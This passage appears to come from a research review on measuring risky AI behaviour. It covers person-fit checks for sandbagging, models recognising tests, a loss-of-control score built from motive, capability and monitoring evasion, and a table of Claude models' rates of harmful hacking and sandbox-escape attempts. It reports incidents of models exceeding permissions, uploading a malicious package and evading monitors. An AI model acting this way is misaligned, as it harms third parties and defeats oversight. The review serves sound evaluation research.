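Fonseca Rivera and colleagues applied l_z to 196 HarmBench questions. They told models they were being tested and instructed them to be as cautious as possible, either throughout or only in certain cases. The models looked safer than usual, which is sandbagging in the sense of unrepresentative behavior. The researchers flagged a run if l_z was −0.87 or lower, a cutoff that also flags 10% of the 171 ordinary models.

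| When the model was extra cautious | Runs flagged by person-fit |
|---|---|
| In its weakest category of harm | 28 of 31 (90%) |
| When a trigger phrase appeared | 29 of 30 (97%) |
| On every question | 11 of 31 (35%) |

Person-fit misses most of the uniform cases because a model that is more cautious on every question looks like an ordinary model with a higher θ. To catch these cases, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compared each model's θ on a 40-question test with an earlier estimate. Uniform caution raised θ by a median of 1.69, and the comparison flagged 84% of those runs. Together, the two checks detected 94% to 97% of the runs of each kind.

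These are good results for an auditor who sees only a model's answers, but they depend on an earlier θ measured when the model behaved normally. A newly released model has no earlier θ to compare against, and the comparison is misleading if a model is always more cautious when tested. A shift in θ can also have an innocent cause, such as a company replacing the model behind an unchanged name. One service's answers to 33.6% of TruthfulQA questions differed from those it gave two months earlier, when repeated runs would normally differ on about 2%.

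False alarms are also a problem. If 20 of 1,000 models were sandbagging selectively, and person-fit caught 90% of them but also flagged 10% of the rest, it would flag 18 sandbaggers and 98 ordinary models. Some of the ordinary models might have odd answer patterns because the questions work differently for their model family. The sandbaggers tested were also following a prompt. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues acknowledge that models trained to sandbag might be harder to catch, and that their experiments don't show the checks would work on a model trained to evade them.

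### How often models recognize a test

A model can adapt to a test without instructions only if it recognizes that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) gave 12 models transcripts of tests and of real use and asked which were which. The models' AUROC, here the chance of rating a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest model did best in each of the three closed model families, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. These scores measure the capability to recognize a test when asked, but models may not think about whether they are being tested otherwise. Reading the scores this way also assumes that the models answer honestly, which nobody has tested.

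Models' unprompted remarks are a poor guide to whether they recognize a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites AISI's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time when asked afterwards, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But the rate of unprompted remarks about being in a test fell from 11.0% to 2.3% between the two models. An evaluator who only searched transcripts for these remarks would have concluded that awareness was declining.

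*The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic looked inside models and found signs of test recognition on about 26% of SWE-bench Verified problems and in 16% of a destructive-coding test, but in under 1% of real conversations.

Evidence on whether models behave differently when they recognize a test is mixed. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which suppressing a model's reasoning about its situation increased covert misbehavior, and adding reasoning about being in a test reduced it. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which reasoning models' statements that they were in a test had little effect on their behavior. The effect of recognizing a test probably differs between models and behaviors, so a small effect on ordinary answers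 is weak evidence about its effect on sabotage.

This matters for Claude Sonnet 5's perfect score on the blackmail test in *Strangers to Themselves*. Anthropic reports that the model's internal representations seem to largely distinguish tests from real use, though with only modest effects on behavior so far. The perfect score could therefore reflect good conduct, recognition of the test, or both. Anthropic had withheld full results from a similar set of tests of Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model often remarked that the scenarios were tests, and Anthropic didn't trust its behavior in them to be representative (Willison, 2025).

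### What recognition does to a propensity score

Vishwarupe and colleagues define the evaluation differential as the rate of a behavior in test-like conditions minus its rate in conditions that resemble real use. In their example, a model schemes in 5% of test runs, below a safety limit of 10%. If the differential is −20 percentage points, the model schemes in 25% of runs in real use, well above the limit.

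They also prove that an average score can't reveal the differential between test-like and realistic cases, because a model that behaves well only in test-like cases can have the same average as one that behaves equally well in both. Adding more questions of the same kind won't separate the two models, and IRT won't either if the evaluator doesn't record which questions were realistic.

Unreliable estimates weaken some claims more than others. If a model sabotages a task during a test, the test has shown that it can. A claim about how often it does so is weaker, and a claim that the rate is below some limit may be false. A company needs this last kind of claim before it reduces supervision.

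Recognizing tests can also distort comparisons between models. Suppose two models misbehave 20% of the time when they think a situation is real and 2% of the time when they recognize a test. If one recognizes 10% of tests and the other recognizes 80%, their measured rates will be 18.2% and 5.6%. The second looks more than three times as safe, although both would misbehave equally often in real use. If more capable models recognize more tests, safety scores will rise with capability even when the tendency to misbehave stays the same.

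An evaluator could look for this by giving each model the same tasks in an obviously artificial version and a realistic one, then checking for DIF between the two. The realistic version has to be convincing, though. On some of the benchmarks that Li and colleagues studied, three frontier models answered "evaluation" more than 83% of the time.

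## The loss-of-control score tested against simulated failures

A score built from imperfect tests can still be useful if it predicts how models later behave. Huang and colleagues, most of them at Tsinghua University, ran the most direct check of this for loss of control. They calculated a "loss-of-control score" (LoC score) for 13 AI models from short tests and compared it with how often the same models got away with harmful acts in longer simulations. The correlation was 0.84. If that figure is reliable, developers could use short tests to estimate a model's risk before deploying it.

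### How the score is calculated

The LoC score is a product of three numbers between 0 and 1:

LoC = M × C × E.

M is misaligned motive, C is harm-enabling capability and E is monitoring evasion. The score multiplies them because loss of control is assumed to require all three at once. Each factor is the average of several aspect scores, and each aspect score is the average of two or three task scores.

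| Factor | Aspects | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned motive | Curiosity, self-preservation, power-seeking, pro-AI bias, sycophancy | 10 |
| Harm-enabling capability | Autonomy, cyberattack skill, knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | 8 |
| Monitoring evasion | Situational awareness, sandbagging, deception, persuasion, sabotage | 11 |

A model with M = 0.4, C = 0.6 and E = 0.5 would score 0.12. The 13 models scored between 0.06 and 0.17. The scores can be used to rank models, but they are not probabilities of failure, so a company can't use them to tell how often a model will fail. Qwen3.5-27B, for example, failed in 32% of the simulations, almost twice the highest LoC score.

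Some tasks are odd measures of their aspects. Half of the curiosity score is the share of ambiguous requests on which a model asks a clarifying question, which most users would want. The situational awareness score is a model's accuracy at recognizing a stage of development or the presence of a monitoring program. It averaged 0.71 across the models, compared with 0.18 for sandbagging and 0.21 for sabotage. Because E is a plain average of five aspects, situational awareness adds an average of 0.14 to it, nearly twice as much as sandbagging and sabotage together. A model with perfect situational awareness would have an E of 0.2 even if it scored zero on the other four aspects.

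### What an IRT version would change

The LoC score averages task scores without estimating how hard each question is or how well it separates models, so it is not an IRT estimate. An IRT version would estimate both, and would give each model θ estimates for motive, capability and evasion, with margins of error. It would also need far more models. The 29 tasks contain about 13,000 items, but Huang and colleagues tested only 16 configurations (13 models, plus three of them with reasoning switched off), so each item could have answers from at most 16 configurations.

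IRT can also express the idea that a failure requires all three factors. The usual multidimensional formula can't, because it adds the abilities together and lets a strength make up for a weakness. A "noncompensatory" formula multiplies separate curves instead:

P(failure) = σ(θ_M − b_M) × σ(θ_C − b_C) × σ(θ_E − b_E).

Each θ is the AI model's level on one factor, and each b is the level the scenario requires. Suppose a model is 2 units above what a scenario requires in both motive and capability, but 2 units below in evasion. The formula gives it a 9% chance of failure. Adding the three differences inside a single curve would give 88%.

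The LoC score is also a product, but it has no term corresponding to b. If a scenario takes almost no technical skill, b_C is very low and the capability curve is close to 1 for every model. Lower capability would still reduce a model's LoC score in that scenario.

A different team, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) at Monash University, fitted this kind of formula to AI models' answers to 1,040 planning problems. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, they report that a two-ability noncompensatory version, which multiplies the abilities, predicted 86.1% of held-out answers correctly, compared with 84.7% for both a one-ability version and a two-ability version that adds them. The gain is small and concerns planning, not misconduct, but it shows that a table of answers can help to decide between multiplying and adding.

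The Tsinghua study does not make that comparison. A plain average of M, C and E would probably rank the 13 models much as the product does, so the correlation of 0.84 is not evidence for multiplying them. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their formula does not specify how the three factors interact.

### The simulations

The simulations cover four kinds of risk: a model extending its own capabilities beyond what its operators authorized, harming competing programs on a shared system, pursuing a hidden aim while appearing to comply, and working with other agents to get around restrictions. Each kind has five scenarios, and each scenario has 20 cases that differ only in surface details, for 400 cases in total. The models worked in isolated test environments with real software tools.

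A case counted as a failure only if the model carried out the risky act and the monitor, another AI model (GPT-4.1), did not catch it. The paper is inconsistent about what the monitor could do. In one place it audits finished runs, and in another it can intervene to prevent harm. If it only audited finished runs, a model that evaded it would not necessarily have evaded a monitor that could have stopped the act.

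To compare models, Huang and colleagues used each model's overall LoC score and average failure rate. For single scenarios, they recalculated the score from the three aspects the scenario was meant to involve, one from each factor.

| What the comparison covers | Data points | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Models, averaged over all scenarios | 13 | 0.84 |
| Every pairing of a model with a scenario | 260 | 0.57 |
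| Extending its own capabilities | 65 | 0.51 |
| Harming competitors | 65 | 0.55 |
| Pursuing a hidden aim | 65 | 0.62 |
| Cooperating to get around restrictions | 65 | 0.64 |

The overall score accounts for 71% of the variance in average failure rates (0.84 squared), while the scenario scores account for 32% of the variance across the 260 pairings. Sampling noise explains some of that gap. If a model's true failure rate in a scenario is 30%, an estimate from 20 cases will typically be off by about 10 percentage points, compared with about 2 for an estimate from 400 independent cases. The correlation across the 20 scenarios was above 0.8 for Kimi-k2.5 and GLM-4.7, but these are selected examples.

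The score is therefore better at ranking models by how often they fail than at showing where a given model will fail. Sina's *AI失控能否被提前观测？* (2026), a Chinese news article about the study, points out that the score can't forecast single cases.

The result is more credible because the formula has no weights that the researchers could tune to fit the failure rates. Fitting several weights to only 13 models would have inflated the correlation.

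Huang and colleagues call the result "prospective", but each model's score and failure rate come from the same version of the model. Nobody has yet used the score to forecast how a later model will behave. The researchers say the tasks will have to keep pace with new tools, multi-agent work and autonomous deployment. The 13 models include GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, whose developers have since released stronger models.

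### How much 13 models can show

The usual way to put a margin of error on a correlation is Fisher's z transformation, which turns r into a number that varies in a roughly normal way:

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)).

With 13 models, the 95% interval for the correlation of 0.84 runs from 0.54 to 0.95. This interval comes from Fisher's z, a transformation of the correlation. *Improved procedures and computer programs for equivalence assessment of correlation coefficients* gives the variance of z as about 1/(N − 3), where N is the number of observations. Here z is 1.22 and its standard error is 1/√10, or 0.32, so the 95% interval for z runs from 0.60 to 1.84 before it is converted back to correlations.

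The relationship is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance, but its strength is uncertain. The score would explain 29% of the variance in failure rates at the lower limit and 90% at the upper limit.

This calculation assumes that the models are independent. Five of the 13 are versions of Alibaba's Qwen and two come from DeepSeek, so the sample covers only eight developers. If we treated it as only eight independent observations, the interval would widen to between 0.33 and 0.97.

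A single unusual model can also strongly affect the correlation in such a small sample. Huang and colleagues included Qwen3-14B, an older and much weaker model, as a baseline, and they do not report the correlation without it. Wang and colleagues found that an apparent trade-off in a small panel of models disappeared in a larger one.

### Whether capability alone would predict as well

Huang and colleagues conclude that capability alone cannot explain the risk. Two equally capable models with different failure rates would be enough to show this in the literal sense. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro come close, since their failure rates differ and their capability scores are similar. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also supports the conclusion, because it was good at recognizing monitoring but much less likely than Gemini 3 Pro to act against it.

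The study doesn't show how much the LoC score would add for a company that already has a capability score. Its text, figure captions and appendix don't give the correlation between failure rates and C alone, or between failure rates and an outside measure such as the Epoch Capabilities Index. Comparing pairs of models like GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro can't answer the question either. Even if capability correlated 0.8 with failure, 36% of the variance would remain unexplained, so two similarly capable models could easily behave differently.

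There are reasons to expect capability to do quite well. C, one of the three factors, includes SWE-bench Verified, an ordinary test of software engineering, and questions from general science benchmarks. E includes situational awareness and persuasion, which are at least partly skills. M may also rise with capability. When three Qwen models ran with reasoning on, their motive scores were 18% to 33% higher than with it off, and their capability scores were generally higher too.

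Some parts of C hardly varied. Scores for knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats all fell between 0.58 and 0.74, whereas monitoring evasion varied more across models than either of the other factors. A factor that is nearly the same for every model can't explain much of the difference in their scores. This supports the conclusion that something besides C matters, though it might be skill at evasion rather than motive.

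A partial correlation that controls for capability could test this, but 13 models are too few for a precise estimate. If the LoC score's partial correlation with failure were 0.6, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.04 to 0.87.

It is also unclear how much the motive score contributes, because the study doesn't report each factor's own correlation with failure. All ten motive tasks use questions or conversation, without tools. Some record behavior. For instance, one sycophancy task challenges a model's correct answer and measures how soon the model gives in. Others ask a model to choose what it would do in a described situation, and its answer can be poor evidence of how it actually behaves.

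Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, gave 25 models a questionnaire about habits such as needless refusal, then had people rate 2,500 samples of the models' behavior. The correlation between the models' answers and their rated behavior averaged only 0.09 (95% interval −0.07 to 0.18). *Strangers to Themselves* found that a model's answers about itself were worse predictors of its behavior than other models' answers about themselves. The same study cites work in which stated preferences did predict behavior in particular settings, so the motive questions could still be informative, though their names don't guarantee it.

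### Changing one model's motives

An experiment on a single model offers better evidence that motives matter. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on examples of good conduct, about 1,000 for each motive. They then reran the 400 cases, along with five general benchmarks covering instruction-following, mathematics, coding and science. They averaged each result over three runs.

| Motives the training targeted | Failure rate | General benchmarks |
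|---|---|---|
| None | 0.32 | 86.2 |
| The highest-scoring one | 0.28 | 85.2 |
| The three scoring above 0.3 | 0.25 | 85.7 |
| All five | 0.25 | 83.5 |

Training on the three highest motives (self-preservation, pro-AI bias and sycophancy) cut the failure rate by about a fifth and lowered the benchmark average by only half a point. This comparison uses the same model before and after training, so it avoids the main weakness of the correlation, which is that the models differ in size, age and developer. A measure of general capability would not have reflected most of the change.

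The drop from 0.32 to 0.25 is moderately well supported. If the 400 cases were independent, the 95% interval for the drop in one run would be about 1 to 13 percentage points. Averaging three runs narrows this interval, but having only 20 distinct scenarios widens it. The 3-point difference between training on one motive and training on three could easily be due to chance.

The cause of the drop is less certain. The simulations involve long tasks with software tools, which none of the five benchmarks tests, so the training could have made the model worse at these tasks without lowering its benchmark average much. The comparison also lacks a control model fine-tuned on the same amount of unrelated or generally cautious material. Without one, we can't tell whether the training weakened particular motives or made the model more careful about everything.

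The experiment also doesn't test the LoC score, because Huang and colleagues don't report the score after training. If the score had fallen about as much as the failure rate, that would have been good evidence that it tracks changes in risk. A much larger fall might have meant that the model had learned to give better answers to the motive questions without behaving correspondingly better.

They also tried telling the monitor which kinds of evasion this model was best at. That lowered the original model's failure rate from 0.32 to 0.30. The rate fell from 0.48 to 0.37 in the scenarios about harming competitors, and from 0.22 to 0.17 in those about cooperation between agents. Since each kind of risk has 100 cases, the failure rate in the other two must have risen by about 4 percentage points on average. Directing the monitor's attention to some kinds of evasion may have made it worse at spotting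 others. Combining this change with the training on three motives brought the overall failure rate down to 0.22.

### A test made from the same parts as the score

Huang and colleagues wrote each scenario around one motive, one capability and one form of evasion from the list that makes up the score. The score and the simulations are based on the same theory of what loss of control involves, although Huang and colleagues describe the simulations as independent outcomes.

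The study can't show whether loss of control requires motive, capability and evasion. If it does, realistic scenarios will contain all three, just as a driving test should involve the things that driving involves, so it is reasonable to build the scenarios around them. But if an important cause of real failures is missing from the list, it is also missing from the scenarios, and the correlation could still be high.

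The sabotage tasks overlap most with the simulations. In those tasks, the model has to complete a risky job while evading a monitor, and its score is how often it evades the monitor when it completes the job. Failure in the simulations means almost the same thing. One of the deception tasks also depends on whether a monitor accepts a false explanation. Part of the correlation may therefore come from comparing a short test of evading monitors with a longer one.

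Other aspects have little or no overlap with the scenarios. Situational awareness, which has the highest published average of any part of E, appears in none of the 20 scenarios. Pro-AI bias and sycophancy, the most pronounced motives, appear in two each, while self-preservation appears in seven. The correlation of 0.84 is therefore little evidence for or against including awareness in the score. Models could also rank differently on overall score if the scenarios had a different mix of motives.

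### Prompts that push towards failure

The paper describes models that "autonomously pursue misaligned objectives", but some of its example prompts leave the models little autonomy. In one, the system prompt explicitly instructs the agent to take the action that counts as risky. In another, it calls the compliance rules obsolete and an obstacle to gaining control. An agent that fails under such prompts may have a motive of its own, or it may just be following instructions.

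*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) makes this criticism of earlier research on AI scheming. It compares that research with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes sign language, in which trainers unknowingly prompted the signs they hoped to see. A sinister story can also make ordinary confusion look alarming. A model told to recommend one dessert, but also told that another is better, may waver between the two, and nobody would consider that a threat to humanity. The paper recommends that researchers test the same conflict of instructions with a harmless story as a control.

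Instructions do have large effects on unsanctioned behavior. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) reports an AISI experiment that independently varied 12 features of 11 test environments and collected over 600,000 samples from 23 models. Whether the prompt gave the model a goal and whether it encouraged the model to act independently were among the features with the largest effects. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that a failure in a scenario built to produce it could reflect a real tendency, such as self-preservation, or merely show that someone can push the model into almost anything. A researcher can tell these apart by removing only the threat to the model and checking whether the behavior stops.

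Failures were much rarer in *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026), where the prompts didn't push the models. The study gave ten models everyday computing tasks in which a shortcut, usually a forbidden one, would help. The models took such shortcuts in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%), even though a shortcut didn't have to escape a monitor's notice to count. When the forbidden shortcut was the only way to finish the task, the rate was 15.7 percentage points higher than in the ordinary version. The models and tasks differ from those in the Tsinghua study, so 5.1% is not directly comparable with Qwen3.5-27B's 32%, but the difference in prompting is a plausible reason for part of the gap.

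Two Gemini models accounted for 66% of the shortcuts that Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues recorded, and Gemini 3 Pro was also among the models more prone to failure in the Tsinghua simulations. This one point of agreement between such different tests suggests that at least some differences between developers are real.

Compliance could explain both the failures and the correlation. Several of the tasks behind the LoC score also require a model to do something objectionable, such as arguing for a false claim or disguising harmful text. A model that refuses such requests will get a low score, and if it also refuses to play its role in the simulations, it will have a low failure rate. The correlation of 0.84 might then largely reflect how readily models refuse, which is also the most likely meaning of the "safety" dimension that Ai2 found. Comparing the failure rates with scores on a refusal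 benchmark such as HarmBench would show how much of the correlation refusal explains.

A model that readily follows harmful instructions is still dangerous, because somebody may give a deployed agent such instructions. But that danger is closer to misuse, and a company would guard against it by controlling who can write the agent's prompts. Those controls would not stop a model that undermined oversight on its own initiative. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that contained simulations are not real losses of control and that more realistic simulations are needed.

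### The same model as monitor and judge

In the simulations, GPT-4.1 was both the monitor, which tried to catch the risky act, and the judge, which decided afterwards whether the act had taken place. The judge's advantages help to separate the two roles: it knew what kinds of suspicious action to look for, saw the full record of the agent's tool use and could inspect the test environment.

If the judge and the monitor still tend to overlook the same acts, the measured failure rate will be too low. Suppose a model carries out the risky act in 50 cases, the monitor misses 20 of them, and the judge overlooks five of the 50. The true number of failures is 20. If the judge's mistakes were unrelated to the monitor's, the judge would overlook about two of those 20, and the study would count 18 failures. If all five of the judge's mistakes fell among the 20, the study would count only 15. The error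 would be largest for the models that are best at hiding what they do, which are the ones it is most important for a loss-of-control score to identify.

Other research shows that such shared errors are common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that AI judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company, because a judge accepts a wrong answer when it would have made the same mistake. Adding more judges may not help much. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that errors correlated at 0.94 or more among judges in panels built from a single Qwen3 model, and that judges from different model families still made correlated errors when they shared a prompt. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues avoided most of this problem by having a program check the final state of the files and services in each test.

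Huang and colleagues describe human checks of their training data, but not of GPT-4.1's judgments. Having people review a sample of each model's cases would show whether GPT-4.1 judges all the models equally accurately. GPT-5.2 would be a good model to start with, because its low failure rate is central to the argument about capability and because OpenAI made both it and GPT-4.1.

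## What a predictive validity study across benchmarks would need to show

Huang and colleagues tested their score against simulations they had written themselves, so the correlation of 0.84 they found doesn't establish that the score predicts anything they didn't design. In a more convincing study, researchers would first choose the outcome, or criterion, that the score has to predict. They can't use a full loss of control, because the score is meant to help prevent one. They have to use a substitute, and their choice limits what the study can show.

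### Substitutes for a loss of control

Researchers could measure the outcome with simulations built by other people, public incident counts, or outsiders' assessments inside AI companies. A good outcome is realistic, independent of the score, and one for which researchers know how many chances each model had to fail.

| Outcome | Realism | Independence from the score | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
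| Simulations by other researchers | Limited, and models may recognize them | High, if they share no tasks or graders with the score | Known exactly |
| Public incident reports | High, though most incidents are minor | High | Unknown |
| Assessments inside developers | High | Doubtful, because assessors also see test results | Possible to learn from company records |

In a simulation, researchers can give every model the same 400 jobs with the same permissions, so differences in failures can't come from differences in how the models are used. But even a new team's results will share errors with the score if the team uses the same AI judge as the benchmarks behind it, or borrows their scenarios. A model that recognizes a simulation may also behave better in it than in real use.

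The best-known incident count comes from the Loss of Control Observatory, which the Centre for Long-Term Resilience runs with AISI funding. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) reports that the Observatory recorded more than 300 incidents in July 2026, almost twice as many as in June, and more than 1,600 over the year. In some cases, an AI system allegedly imitated a user's writing style to grant itself consent. Most incidents did little harm, so they are not losses of control in the narrow sense.

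The Observatory collects its cases from posts on X. According to Eastern Eye (2026), somebody has to notice an incident, recognize that it matters and post about it, and most of the people who did so this year were software developers. The total is therefore probably too low, but a bigger problem for a validity study is that nobody knows how much people used each model. Suppose model F has 60 reports from 30 million jobs and model G has 20 reports from 5 million. G has a third as many reports as F but twice as many per job.

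The July increase is hard to interpret for the same reason. Models may have behaved worse, or people may have used them more. People may also have been more alert because OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its models had broken out of a test environment.

Other databases don't solve this problem. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, reports that the AI Incident Database added 148 incidents from May to July. That is less than half the Observatory's figure for July alone, although the database covers AI harms of every kind. OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), an entry in an international incident monitor, repeats the Observatory's figures, so a researcher who pooled the sources could count the same posts twice.

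Researchers would also have to classify each incident report. MIT's tracker does this automatically, so a pilot described in *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) compared eight language models with expert reviewers. A validity study would need a similar check, particularly if an AI model had also graded the benchmarks behind the score.

Assessments inside AI companies could provide the missing information about use. METR planned to assess each company's loss-of-control risk periodically (METR, 2025) and tried this in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and to private information about how the companies used and monitored AI.

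In October 2026, METR set out new terms for this work that let it disclose whether a company redacted anything and whether a finding depends on the redacted material. Under these terms, METR reported in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) under older terms that let Anthropic veto publication. Anthropic redacted nothing from that review, but the reviewers had seen only the company's own report. The new terms are better because readers know when evidence is missing, although readers still can't check the missing evidence.

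METR's assessments have two other drawbacks as an outcome measure. They apply to companies, whereas benchmark scores apply to models. If METR assessed ten companies twice a year, researchers would have only 20 judgments a year to compare with hundreds of scores. METR also draws on its own tests of the models and on system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, so benchmark results can influence its judgments. Psychologists call this criterion contamination. For example, when a manager rates the work of an employee whose entrance test score they know, the rating can agree with the score partly because the manager knew it.

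Company records would be more useful than an overall judgment. For each model, a company could report how many jobs it ran, what permissions it gave the model, how it monitored the work and how many incidents it confirmed. The incident count would still depend on the monitoring. According to METR, one of its employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, found new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal monitoring in three weeks of testing.

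Researchers also need the monitoring records because supervision can make an accurate score look wrong. If a score correctly identifies the riskiest model and the company responds by supervising that model most closely, it may have the fewest incidents.

Independent simulations are the best main outcome because only they combine known exposure with enough models for a statistical test. Company records should be a second outcome because they can show whether the simulations resemble real use. Public reports are most useful as a source of new scenarios.

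### What could have predicted the Claude break-ins

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. Each model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left access open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence or evade oversight, and people could still stop the models. The incidents were therefore not losses of control in the narrow sense, but they were real events that nobody designed to match a score.

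Even here, it is uncertain how often the models had the opportunity to attack. Anthropic found the first three incidents, which comprised six runs, by searching about 141,000 transcripts of exercises in which Claude might have reached the internet, so the rate was about one run in 23,500. After finding a fourth incident among transcripts that the search had missed, Anthropic checked about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no others as severe. The seven runs in all four incidents are about one in 69 million of that total. The relevant rate is how often a model attacks when it has real internet access and is stuck on its task, and neither total counts only those runs.

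Single incidents also involve luck. An internal research model about as capable as Mythos 5 stopped its attack after identifying the target as real. When Anthropic reran the model from points in the same transcript, it usually kept attacking. Even a perfect measure of the model's tendencies couldn't have predicted whether it would stop in that one run.

Anthropic therefore built simulations of similar situations. One measured how often a model took at least one severely harmful action, such as breaking into a third party's system, during a hacking exercise that it could solve only by going outside the permitted scope. Another measured how often a model tried to leave its sandbox, the isolated environment it runs in.

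| Model | Severely harmful action | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

A capability score would not have identified Mythos 5 as the riskier model. Mythos 5.1 is more capable, but it took severely harmful actions less than half as often and never tried to leave its sandbox.

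The two simulations also rank the models differently. Across the eight models, the rank correlation between the two columns is exactly zero. Eight models are too few to show that the two behaviors are unrelated, since the 95% interval runs from about −0.7 to 0.7, and Anthropic doubts that its simulations order the models precisely. But a company choosing the safest model would pick Sonnet 5 by the first column and Mythos 5.1 by the second. A validity study therefore needs several kinds of outcome and should report each separately.

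The situation mattered just as much when Anthropic gave models the original transcripts and let them take the next step. Claude Opus 5 always declined to proceed when it started from a point in Mythos 5's incident, but almost never when it started from a point in the research model's incident.

Refusal scores would probably have been little help, because the exercise was legitimate and the harm came from how far the models went to complete it.

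Anthropic's own audits before release did not show signs of misalignment this severe. The company had trained two versions of Mythos 5 and released the one with slightly worse results on its alignment tests. Employees found that version more usable, and the difference in test results was no larger than the usual variation between training runs. Anthropic now thinks it was a mistake to leave some alignment training out of the released version. The small difference may have been a real warning sign, but the tests were too imprecise to confirm it.

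Even a measure that Anthropic designed after the incidents would not have picked out Mythos 5. The measure rates biased reasoning, such as explaining away signs that a target is real, from 1 (best) to 10. Mythos 5 averaged about 4, slightly better than Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, although both of those models took severely harmful actions less than half as often as Mythos 5 in the hacking exercise.

Cheating rates, such as those Gray Swan publishes, are a more promising candidate. When Anthropic simulated part of the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face, none of the eight models carried it out. A version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained in settings that rewarded cheating carried out the attack in 38% of runs. This suggests that a tendency to cheat can lead to such attacks, but the evidence comes from one deliberately altered model.

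An early warning about Mythos 5 would have been valuable. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that AISI reported a separate incident in which the same model took unauthorized actions on the live internet after AISI had deliberately given it access. Because different organizations ran the two tests, a single faulty exercise is less likely to explain both incidents.

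### Fixing the scores before collecting outcomes

So that no one can adjust the scores to suit the outcomes, researchers should publish every model's score before anyone runs the simulations. They also have to fix the scoring procedure. For an IRT score, this means freezing each question's difficulty and discrimination, so that adding new models can't shift the scale, and deciding in advance which answers count as safe, how to treat refusals, and which tools and settings each model gets. They should also record the exact version of each model. The two versions of Mythos 5 show that one name could have covered models with different tendencies.

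A different team should then measure the outcomes, using a different method. If the score comes from questions in a chat, the outcomes could come from long tasks that use software tools, where a program checks the final state of files and permissions. People who judge the unclear cases shouldn't know the models' scores or developers.

The rules for counting a failure have to be equally definite. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) described the incidents as closer to operational failures. By September, the company had concluded that they involved misalignment, because it no longer took the models' statements about being in a simulation at face value. A researcher coding the incidents might have recorded no misconduct in July but would have recorded several cases in September.

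A rule based on a model's actions avoids much of this difficulty. One of Anthropic's AI monitors flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, in which the model kept describing the environment as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. A study that relied on the monitor's results with the reasoning included would have recorded almost no misbehavior in one of the worst runs.

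Real incidents need more investigation before a study can use them as outcomes. According to The Decoder, METR thinks outside investigators need to rerun the models in similar situations, read complete transcripts and interview staff, which could take weeks or months. Anthropic has since agreed to let METR investigate on roughly these terms, initially for eight weeks.

Researchers should also test the score on material that wasn't used to build it. They should hold back whole benchmarks, which is a harder and more relevant test than holding back random questions, because questions from one benchmark share a format and often a grader. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues did this when they predicted results on benchmarks left out of their predictor's training data.

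The study should also hold back later generations of models for testing. Among the four older Claude models, from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8, the rate of severely harmful actions was between 21% and 39%. A forecast based on their average would have been about 27% for Mythos 5, but the actual rate was three times as high. Splitting old and new models at random between fitting and testing would hide this kind of error, because the predictor would be fitted to some of the new models.

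### The baseline to beat

The score has to improve on what a company could predict without it. A reasonable baseline uses a capability index such as the ECI, the model's release date and its developer. The researchers could fit

P(failure) = σ(c₀ + c₁C + c₂T + c₃S + d),

where C is the capability index, T is the release date, S is the safety score and d is an adjustment for each developer. They would estimate the constants from older models, once with S and once without it, and use both versions to forecast failures in newer ones. The score is useful only if the version that includes S makes better forecasts.

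The baseline should include release date because developers change their safety training over time. The table of Claude models runs roughly from oldest to newest, and the rank correlation between a model's position and its rate of attempts to leave the sandbox is −0.81. Any score that rose with each release would therefore have seemed to predict those attempts well, even if it measured only release order. The same score would have failed on the other simulation, where the correlation with position is +0.33.

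Including the developer has a similar purpose. If one company's models refuse more often and also fail less often, a refusal score will predict failures across companies, even if refusal has no effect on them. A company choosing a supplier may not care why the score predicts failures, but it could make the same prediction from the supplier's name.

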